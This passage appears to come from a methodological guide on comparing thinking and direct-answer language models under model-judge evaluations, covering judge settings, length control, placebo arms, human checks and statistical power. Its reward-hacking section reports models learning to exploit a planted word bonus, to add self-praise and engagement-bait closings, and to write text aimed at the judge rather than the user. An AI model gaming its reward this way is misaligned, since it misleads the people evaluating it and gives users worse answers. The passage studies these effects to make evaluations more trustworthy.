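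The 55.4% is a rough estimate because Young searched for keywords, and a common word such as "source" or "pattern" can easily appear by chance in a thought thousands of tokens long. Reading the thoughts would also not reveal every case in which the hint had an influence. In 11.8% of the cases, neither the thought nor the response contained any of the keywords, so a thought that doesn't mention the hint is not proof that the hint had no influence.

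Judges assessing the thoughts need separate questions, such as whether the reasoning is correct and whether the response leaves out something important. Showing judges the thoughts and asking only which response is better mixes these questions with the quality of the response.

When users will see the model's thoughts, the best plan is to run the evaluation twice, once with the thoughts hidden from judges and once with them displayed, and report both win rates. If the thinking model wins 54% of comparisons with its thoughts hidden and 61% with them displayed, the 54% is the evidence that thinking produced better responses, and the other seven percentage points are the effect of displaying the thoughts. A developer who used verdicts from the second run as a training reward would be teaching the model to write thoughts that appeal to judges.

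## Checking the judges with humans, other models and tests for reward hacking

A thinking model can win a comparison without giving users better answers, even when the judge can't see its thoughts and response length and compute are equal. Training reinforces any thought that leads to a high-scoring response, whether the thought catches a nut allergy or plans a flattering opening line. If the evaluation judge also scores that opening line highly, either thought will raise the win rate.

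Reward hacking is when a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score should measure. Both thinking and direct models do it, but a comparison between them becomes unreliable if the thinking model does it more, or in ways that the evaluator's controls miss.

### A planted flaw in the reward

Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by planting a flaw in the reward. They repeated reinforcement learning for the warm-started thinking and direct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but added a bonus of half a standard deviation of the reward whenever the response contained the word "absolutely". The table shows the percentage of outputs with the word.

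| Training step | Direct model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

The thinking model learned to use the word much sooner, even though it had fewer chances to discover the bonus. GRPO can reinforce the word only when some of a prompt's eight outputs contain it and others do not. If outputs are independent, this happens at the starting rates on about 8% of prompts for the thinking model and 22% for the direct one. The experiment does not explain the difference in speed, and it tested only one word, with one run per model.

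The speed matters because a matched comparison usually stops both models at the same step. A judge that rewarded the word "absolutely" would have strongly favored the thinking model at step 70, but not at step 100. The main training runs lasted 120 steps, long enough for both models to learn to exploit a flaw this simple. With a subtler flaw, the thinking model might still be ahead when training stops.

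An evaluator with saved checkpoints can compare the two models at several training steps. If the thinking model's lead shrinks as training continues, that model may only have learned the same things sooner than the other, whether or not they were useful.

### Habits from ordinary training

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking in the same two models after training without the bonus. They measured four features of the models' responses to AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts before and after reinforcement learning.

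| Change during reinforcement learning | Direct model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses that close by inviting the user to continue | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Both models' responses grew by almost the same amount, so growth in length does not distinguish them. Style control corrects for lists, which the direct model added more of, but none of the usual adjustments corrects for self-praise or engagement-seeking closings. This could bias an adjusted score toward the thinking model, although this thinking model was slightly behind in the style-controlled Arena-Hard scores.

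A rough calculation suggests that self-praise alone doesn't explain the thinking model's 5.6-point lead on AlpacaEval. If the two models praised themselves equally often before reinforcement learning, the share of responses containing self-praise is now about 10 percentage points higher for the thinking model. To account for the whole lead, self-praise would have to raise a response's chance of winning by 54 percentage points, which is hard to believe. If self-praise and engagement-seeking closings each raised that chance by 20 points, together they would account for 3.2 points of the lead.

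These habits could therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it. The 20 points is a guess, and an evaluator could measure the actual effect by deleting the phrases and repeating the match. The list also includes only the habits the researchers knew to look for.

### High scores for responses that exploit the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that a high-scoring answer can be far from good. They trained small models with rewards from Qwen3 judges, which had learned from the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. They then used gpt-oss-120b to score the small models' answers.

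Some of the Qwen3 judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. Models trained with the immediate judges eventually earned almost perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, so training appeared to have worked.

A model built on Llama-3.1-8B learned to write text aimed at the judge instead of helping the user, a pattern the researchers found throughout the 100 responses they read. The model still scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and slightly below OpenAI's o3. Another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, even with style control.

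Arena-Hard used a judge that had played no part in training, GPT-4.1, as well as new prompts and a different way of scoring, but it did not expose the problem. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses. A judge from another developer would have been a better check, and reading a few dozen responses would have been better still.

High agreement with a trusted judge on ordinary responses is also weak evidence of how a judge will score responses that a model has optimized against it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first reached 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for the models trained with the larger judge and rose for those trained with the smaller one.

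All the models trained in this study responded directly, so a model can exploit a judge without generating thoughts first. The study also provides no evidence that the thinking models described earlier did anything so extreme. The exploits took hold after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, and models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not score as high on Arena-Hard.

### How a judge's own reasoning changes its verdicts

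Letting a judge model think changes both its accuracy and the compute it uses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models as judges, with thinking on and off, on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with compute relative to the same judge without thinking.

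| Category | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.47 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.87 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 1.50 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.45 |

On average, thinking added 10.5 points at 1.82 times the compute. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points at about eight times the compute, and combining several verdicts given without thinking added less than one point at three times the compute.

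Thinking hardly helped on ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time. The Chat Hard figures are probably the better guide to judging a matched pair of models, whose responses are often close in quality. But some judges are too weak even with thinking on. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on Chat Hard, worse than guessing.

More reasoning also brings diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 79.9 at an average of 43 reasoning tokens, 86.0 at 200 and 89.3 at 982.

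Thinking makes a judge less sensitive to surface features but not immune to them, so an evaluation with a thinking judge still needs length control. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 83% without. When they had another model pad the worse response, the judge kept its verdict 83% of the time with thinking and 74% without.

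#### Why both arms need the same settings

Changing the judge's accuracy changes the win rate even if every response stays the same. Suppose model A is truly better on a share t of prompts, and the judge picks the better response with probability a, whichever model wrote it. The measured win rate is

t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a).

A less accurate judge pulls every win rate closer to 50%. With the average accuracies above, a model that is better than the reference on 60% of prompts would score 55.8% under the judge without thinking and 57.9% under the judge with thinking. A model that is better on only 20% would score 32.5% without thinking and 26.2% with it.

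If an evaluator scores the direct model with one judge setting and the thinking model with another, the resulting difference could be as large as the gains from thinking. Both models need the same judge model and version, with the same thinking mode, reasoning effort, instructions and token limit. Mismatches are easy to miss when each model is compared with a fixed reference, because the two scores may come from runs made months apart. A head-to-head match uses one set of verdicts for both models, but comparing it with another match, such as a placebo test, still requires the same judge settings in both.

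A judge can be unfair even when the settings are identical. For example, one that rewards self-praise will favor the model that praises itself more.

The judge's compute is part of the evaluation and does not count toward either model's inference budget, unless the judge also selects the response in best-of-n sampling.

### What 50 human rankings can support

In a blind human evaluation, Bhaskar and colleagues ranked responses to 50 random WildBench prompts from the thinking and direct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The thinking model had a 62% win rate over the direct model and beat the much larger 70B model on 60% of prompts.

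They also report each model's mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a first place counts as 1, a second as ½ and a third as ⅓. If there were no ties, this average and the win rate together determine how often each model finished first, second and third.

| Place | Thinking, 8B | Direct, 8B | Instruct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| Second | 7 | 13 | 30 |
| Third | 16 | 24 | 10 |

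The thinking model came first on more than half of the prompts but last on almost a third. The larger model usually ranked in the middle because its answers were very short, though the raters preferred them on some prompts, such as math problems. The researchers noticed no significant difference in length between the thinking and direct models' answers.

The interval calculated earlier for the 62% win rate, about 49% to 75%, just includes 50%. If the two models were evenly matched, one would still win at least 31 of 50 comparisons about 6% of the time by chance, counting only wins in the observed direction. The result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, though it makes a strong human preference for the direct model unlikely. It is also consistent with the models' AlpacaEval scores, which imply a head-to-head win rate of about 56%. Distinguishing a true rate of 56% from an even match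 would take around 600 prompts.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers seem to have ranked the outputs themselves, as the phrase "we then ranked" suggests. The description gives neither the number of raters nor how often they agreed. Even with the models' names hidden, the ranking may not have been blind, because someone who had read many outputs during the project might recognize the direct model by its bullet points or the thinking model by its self-praise.

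Independent raters would fix this, but careful comparisons are slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of different strengths and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model. If each comparison took ten minutes, having three people each judge 200 pairs would take 100 hours in total.

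Even then, individual verdicts would be noisy. Feng and colleagues found that human judgments were inconsistent on about a third of pairs on complex tasks. Human verdicts are still the best evidence of what people prefer, but an evaluator should average over several raters.

### When preference and correctness part

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so a model cannot score well by pleasing a judge. *Thinking LLMs* includes such a test on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives accuracy with the ordinary prompt and with an added instruction to output only the number. The trained copies are from the fourth round of training.

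| Model | Training instructions | Ordinary prompt | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, responding directly | None | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Seed, prompted to think | None | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| Direct copy | Synthetic | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| Thinking copy, generic prompt | Synthetic | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| Thinking copy, generic prompt | UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 10.2 |
| Thinking copy, specific prompt | UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 43.4 |

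The last row shows the copy that produced the headline Arena-Hard result. The Arena-Hard judge scored it 16.7 points above the seed, but its accuracy on school math was 8.6 points lower than the seed's.

Thinking may not have caused the drop, since the table has no direct-answer version trained on UltraFeedback for comparison. The two models in the only matched pair, both trained on synthetic instructions, were about equally accurate with the ordinary prompt. Yet Wu and colleagues found that judges consistently favored thinking in categories that included math. Both results can be right because the judged prompts were different from GSM8K's, but a judge's preference for a model's math answers is weak evidence that more of them are correct.

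In the last column, where the instruction was to output only the number, the thinking copy trained on synthetic instructions got 21.4% right, against 51.3% for the direct copy. This is more surprising, because a thinking model can still do its working in the thought. Apparently, either preference training had not taught it to use its thoughts for arithmetic, or the instruction discouraged it from writing the working anywhere. Wu and colleagues conclude that their set-up does not suit math, which made up only 2.2% of the training instructions.

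The models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained show a similar split on IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as not using commas. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 before the warm start and reinforcement learning. Afterward, the direct version scored 61.2 and the thinking version 57.1, although both had improved enormously on WildBench. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a response follows such instructions.

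The next table compares their matched pairs after GRPO on three checkable tests, with the direct model first. MATH-500 has 500 hard math problems, and PopQA has about 14,000 factual questions.

| Backbone | MATH-500 | IFEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 / 19.4 | 36.8 / 36.4 | 24.5 / 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 / 64.4 | 38.4 / 46.8 | 24.4 / 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6 / 45.2 | 61.2 / 57.1 | 31.8 / 34.0 |
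| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8 / 65.0 | 63.0 / 60.1 | 21.9 / 22.5 |

The thinking model leads in only five of the 12 comparisons, although it has the higher chat average with all four backbones. Two of its leads are large, on PopQA with Llama-3.1-8B and on IFEval with Qwen2.5-7B. These tests provide no sign that thinking made the models more accurate in general. Thinking could still produce better meal plans, because planning a useful response and solving a math problem are different skills.

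A closer check would use open-ended requests with parts that a program or a careful reader can verify. A request for a week of dinners could specify seven meals, no nuts and at most 300 words. The evaluator can then compare how often each model meets all three conditions and see whether the judge prefers the response that meets them.

Developers can also add checkable tasks to training. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained on an equal mix of chat and math prompts, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 19.4 to 24.0 on MATH-500 but fell from 52.3 to 39.0 on AlpacaEval. The thinking version still outperformed the direct version on both benchmarks and on WildBench.

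### A procedure for checking the judges

1. **Read the responses first.** Take a random sample from each model, along with the responses that the training reward scored highest. Look for text that addresses the judge, praises the response or avoids the request.
2. **Use a final judge that is unrelated to the training reward.** It should not be the reward model, a model built from it or the source of the preferences that trained it. Wu and colleagues used one judge, STE, both to train models and to evaluate them, and the thinking copy did better in STE's verdicts when STE had also supplied the training reward. Yet that set-up also produced the thinking copy's large deficit on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 was the judge. Training both arms with the same reward doesn't remove this problem, because one arm may learn the reward's quirks better.
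3. **Add a second judge from another model family.** Give it the same stored responses and instructions, in both orders. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4o for AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard, so these two benchmarks do not provide independent opinions in this sense.
4. **Collect human verdicts on a random sample of the prompts.** Use raters from outside the project, with at least three for each pair. Pairs on which the machine judges disagree are worth extra human attention, but they should stay out of the human win rate because they are not a random sample.
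5. **Run tasks with checkable answers.** Include some that resemble the requests in the preference evaluation, and test both models with the same instructions.

The order swap in the third step matters even with strong judges. Feng and colleagues gave judges six answers to each question, all from the same model, and compared every pair in both orders. The best judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of these difficult pairs. Panels of judges improved performance by up to 15%, and having a judge write its own criteria first reduced inconsistency by 16%. Deeper reasoning helped only slightly. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, though, since one that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

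For the human sample, the direction of disagreements between people and the judge is more informative than how often they agree. Suppose the judge prefers the thinking model on 60% of 200 prompts, people prefer it on 53%, and the two disagree on 30%. The judge then favors the thinking model by seven points more than people do. The standard error of that gap is √((0.30 − 0.07²)/200), or 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 14.5. In this case, 200 prompts would be too few to tell whether the judge was biased toward the thinking model or merely noisy.

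## Running the full design and reporting the result

The full design includes all of these controls in one experiment with four arms. Every arm uses the same prompts and the same judge.

1. The direct model writes one response.
2. The direct model writes several responses and a selector keeps the best (best-of-n), with n chosen so that this arm uses as much inference compute as the thinking model.
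3. A placebo copy, trained like the thinking model but with filler in place of thoughts, writes one response.
4. The thinking model writes a thought and one response.

The judge compares each arm's responses with those of a fixed reference model and sees no thoughts. On a random subset of prompts, it also makes separate calls to judge the thinking model's stored responses with the thoughts shown. The common reference puts all the arms on one scale, and a separate comparison between the thinking and direct models gives their head-to-head win rate.

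Judging 805 prompts in both orders across the four arms takes 6,440 judge calls. Showing the judge the thoughts for a subset of 300 prompts adds 600 calls, and the head-to-head match adds 1,610.

### What each difference answers

The scores in this example are invented. The direct model scores 40 with or without length control, because its responses are about as long as the reference's. The thinking model scores 57 with its thoughts shown, 52 with them hidden, and 49 with them hidden and length controlled. With length control, best-of-n scores 45 and the placebo copy scores 41. To keep the example simple, the thinking model's score with thoughts hidden is also 52 on the subset.

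| Difference | Points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 57 − 40 | 17 | None of the questions below, because it mixes several effects |
| 57 − 52 | 5 | How much does showing the thoughts sway the judge? |
| 52 − 40 | 12 | Are the thinking model's responses better at their natural length? |
| 49 − 40 | 9 | Are they better at equal visible length? |
| 49 − 45 | 4 | Is thinking a better use of compute than extra samples? |
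| 49 − 41 | 8 | Does the content of the thoughts matter? |
| 45 − 40 | 5 | How much do extra samples help the direct model? |
| 41 − 40 | 1 | Do extra tokens help when they have no relevant content? |

A developer who showed the judge the thoughts and ignored length would report a gain of 17 points. A user who never sees the thoughts gets responses that are 12 points better. A company that could use the same compute for best-of-n gains only four points by choosing thinking instead.

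Length control removes three points, but some of those may be credit for useful content rather than padding. The two placebo differences are easier to interpret when the placebo is a separately trained copy than when it is the finished thinking model with filler inserted.

### Why the differences do not add up

The figures in the table can't be read as each rival explanation's share of the 17 points, because they add up to 21: 5 points for showing the thoughts, 3 for length, 5 for extra compute spent on samples and 8 for the content of the thoughts.

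The steps always add up to the total difference, because each starts where the last one ended, but the credit each factor gets depends on the route from 57 down to 40. The route through the placebo copy has steps of 5, 3, 8 and 1, which credits eight points to the thoughts and one to extra compute. The route through best-of-n has steps of 5, 3, 4 and 5, which credits four points to thinking and five to extra compute. The results differ because filler and extra samples use compute differently, and the direct model in this example benefits more from extra samples.

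The order can matter even when each factor has a single definition. Suppose the evaluator also runs best-of-2 with the thinking model, and this combination scores 51 after length control.

| | One response | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 40 | 45 |
| Thinking model | 49 | 51 |

Adding thinking first gains nine points, and then adding a second sample gains two. Adding the second sample first gains five, and then adding thinking gains six. If the two gains were independent, the combination would score 54, but it scores 51. This interaction would arise if both methods corrected the same failures. For example, if the model already accounts for the nut allergy after thinking, there is less to gain from a selector that would have picked the nut-free plan.

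One remedy is to average each factor's gain over both orders. Thinking then gets (9 + 6)/2, or 7.5 points, and the second sample gets (5 + 2)/2, or 3.5, which add up to the full 11. This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends this kind of averaging for explaining why a bank's forecast has changed, because the shares still add up to the total and don't depend on one arbitrary order.

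Each added factor doubles the number of arms, because the evaluator needs a score for every combination. Two factors require four arms, and four require 16. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how a model's training settings affect its performance, also uses all subsets of the settings, because changing them one by one can miss interactions. Some combinations are impossible, such as showing the judge the thoughts of a model that has none.

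Averaging can also produce a useless number. In *Thinking LLMs*, thoughts lowered the score by 7.6 points before preference training and raised it by 4.1 points after. These effects average to a Shapley value of −1.8 points, although thoughts helped the trained model. A developer who has already decided to train the model needs the 4.1-point figure. It is usually better to report the scores and the differences that answer a stated question, without dividing the total gap among the factors.

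### How many prompts the comparison needs

For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points for one score and at most 2.5 points for the difference between two independent scores. Pairing the verdicts by prompt usually reduces the standard error of the difference. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired difference had about the same standard error as a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. The paper's examples are mostly coding and math tests, so evaluators should still compute the correlation from their own verdicts.

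To have an 80% chance that a 95% interval excludes zero, the number of prompts needs to be about

n = 3.9 × (1 − r)/d²,

where d is the true difference, written as a fraction, and r is the correlation. This assumes scores near 50% and verdicts of 0 or 1.

| Correlation | Prompts to detect 4 points | Prompts to detect 2 points | Smallest difference 805 prompts can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 2,450 | 9,800 | 7.0 points |
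| 0.5 | 1,230 | 4,910 | 4.9 points |
| 0.8 | 490 | 1,960 | 3.1 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, AlpacaEval is slightly too small to detect a four-point gain reliably and far too small for a two-point gain. In the invented example, the four-point lead over best-of-n would have an interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 points, not counting the error that length control adds. The one-point difference between the placebo and direct arms would be indistinguishable from zero.

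The correlation can differ between pairs of arms. As Wang points out, two arms with similar responses will agree on most prompts even if both differ from a third. No single error bar per arm is right for every comparison, so the evaluator has to calculate the error separately for each pair.

#### More responses per prompt

An evaluator who can't find more prompts can draw more responses to each one. Part of a score's error comes from the choice of prompts and part from randomness in the responses, and averaging over several responses reduces only the second part. In an example from Miller where prompt difficulty is spread evenly, drawing two responses per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and drawing four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many responses are drawn.

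Averaging over several responses tends to help more with paired differences, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach statistical significance. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and a paired comparison that also averages over responses needs 2 to 4.

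Setting the sampling temperature to zero is not a good substitute. It changes the model's behavior, and Miller gives an example in which it triples the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove.

The judge also adds noise. *SGDPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of DPO, finds that repeated GPT judgments of identical content vary notably more on AlpacaEval than on MT-Bench, another benchmark with a model judge. Repeating the judge calls on stored responses averages out this noise without generating new responses.

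### Calculating the intervals

The paired formula works for raw win rates. Length-controlled scores need a bootstrap, which imitates the effect of drawing a new set of prompts.

1. Draw 805 prompts at random from the original 805, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep every arm's verdicts together, including both orders and any repeated responses.
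3. Refit the length regression for each arm and recalculate all the scores and differences.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each difference is its interval.

If some prompts are related, such as several turns from one conversation, the evaluator should draw whole groups instead. Ignoring the groups can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignores grouping. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired, grouped and bootstrap comparisons.

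A published standard error may also belong to a different score from the one it appears beside. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a standard error of 1.3 points, calculated by AlpacaEval's official software, for a Llama 3 model trained with DPO. That figure matches the simple formula for the standard error of the model's raw win rate (16.8%), so it is not the standard error of its length-controlled win rate (9.4%).

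A null test checks the whole procedure. The evaluator generates a second set of responses from the direct model and treats it as another arm. The two sets should score about the same, and a clear difference would point to a bug or a change in the judge between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

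The design produces many comparisons, and with enough of them one will look significant by chance. With five independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is about 23%. The evaluator should name one primary comparison before seeing the results and correct the rest for multiple testing. Mirzaei used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, the next smallest by four, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

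### Training runs and checkpoints

#### Several training seeds

None of these intervals covers the randomness of training. A seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a somewhat different model. The result tables in *Thinking LLMs* and in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues list one score per model, with no spread across seeds.

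Estimates of this spread differ widely. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval across five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports variation between training runs of roughly twice the usual sampling error.

The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about a four-point gain. With 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 1.8 points. A spread of 0.6 points per arm raises it to 2.0, and the gain is still just significant. If the spread were 3.5 points, twice the sampling error, the standard error would be 5.3, and a single pair of training runs would provide almost no evidence about the recipe. Five seeds per arm would reduce the standard error to 2.8.

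Training with several random seeds matters when the claim is about a training method. A company choosing between two finished models doesn't need to do this, because it will deploy those exact models.

#### Which checkpoint to compare

The apparent benefit of Thought Preference Optimization depends heavily on when training stops. The table covers the main set-up in *Thinking LLMs* and lists the direct copy's score first in each cell.

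| Round | AlpacaEval | Gap | Arena-Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 / 31.0 | −6.6 | 29.9 / 26.6 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 41.1 / 44.9 | 3.8 | 33.0 / 33.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 45.2 / 52.5 | 7.3 | 31.7 / 33.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 48.4 / 50.8 | 2.4 | 32.2 / 37.3 | 5.1 |
| Best of each arm | 48.4 / 52.5 | 4.1 | 33.0 / 37.3 | 4.3 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, the gap falls from 7.3 to 2.4 points on AlpacaEval but grows from 2.0 to 5.1 on Arena-Hard, so the results don't show whether the benefit of thinking was growing or shrinking when training ended. The direct copy was also still improving on AlpacaEval, by 3.2 points in the last round, so further training might have narrowed the gap.

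The last row does not describe an actual pair of models. The thinking copy that scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval scored 33.7 on Arena-Hard, and the one that scored 37.3 on Arena-Hard scored 50.8 on AlpacaEval. Comparing the final copy of each arm gives gains of 2.4 and 5.1 points.

If four checkpoints are equally good and each test score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the highest score will overstate the model's quality by about 1.8 points on average. With eight checkpoints, the overstatement rises to 2.5 points. Errors on the same prompts are correlated, so the actual overstatement is smaller, but an arm with more checkpoints or prompt formats to choose from still has an advantage.

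The fix is to choose one checkpoint per arm by the same rule, without looking at the test results. Wu and colleagues used 1,500 validation prompts to choose a checkpoint within each round, and they could have used the same prompts to choose between rounds.

Alternatively, the evaluator can average the gap over several late checkpoints, which also reduces noise. In one example, Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with single checkpoints and 3.5 when he averaged over five consecutive ones. The average describes several checkpoints, though, so a developer still has to test the one it plans to release.

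### What to report

A reader should be able to check the main claim from the following details.

- How the two models' training differed, how many seeds each arm had, and the rule for choosing checkpoints.
- The number of prompts, where they came from, and whether any are related.
- The judge's model version, settings and instructions, how it scored ties, and exactly what text it saw.
- Raw and length-controlled scores for every arm, with the average lengths of the thoughts and responses.
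- Inference compute per request for every arm, including the selector and any discarded outputs.
- The number of failed outputs in each arm and how the evaluator counted them.
- The type of placebo, and whether a helpful change to the thoughts improved the responses.
- The primary comparison, and every other comparison made.

For each comparison, Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, the confidence interval and the correlation. For the hypothetical lead over best-of-n, these would be +4.0 points, a standard error of 1.8, a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 7.5 and a correlation of 0.50.

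Publishing the stored responses and verdicts is more useful than any summary, because readers can test a different length adjustment, try another judge, or calculate a paired interval that the original report left out. Mirzaei released every model output so that others could check his grading.

### Designs for a smaller budget

Few evaluators can afford four arms and several training runs. Each of the smaller designs below can support a narrower claim.

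| Design | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| One hybrid model with thinking on and off, responses only | Turning thinking on improves this model's responses | Training a model to think is better than training it to answer directly |
| One thinking model and one matched direct model, responses only | This thinking model gives better responses than this direct model | The recipe would give the same gain with another seed |
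| The same pair, plus best-of-n for the direct model | Thinking is a better use of this amount of compute than extra samples | The content of the thoughts causes the gain |
| One open thinking model with its own, filler and swapped thoughts | The responses depend on what the thoughts say | The thinking model is better than a direct model |
| The same pair, judged by people on 50 prompts | One model is much better than the other | The models are equally good, if the result is close |

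The last design can reliably detect only a true head-to-head win rate of about 70%. With 200 prompts, the figure is about 60%.

Some of the controls are easy to add. Hiding the thoughts takes a few lines of code, and a length-controlled score uses the verdicts the evaluator already has. Best-of-n needs no training, only more responses, a selector and some judge calls. A placebo copy and extra seeds take a lot of compute, so they should come last unless the claim is about why thinking helps or about the training recipe.

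Adding arms can also leave too few prompts for the main comparison. Suppose an evaluator can pay for 2,400 judged responses. Two arms would get 1,200 prompts each, enough to detect a difference of about four points at a correlation of 0.5. Four arms would get 600 each, which raises the smallest detectable difference to 5.7 points. If the expected gain is around four points, it is better to use two arms and answer one question properly.
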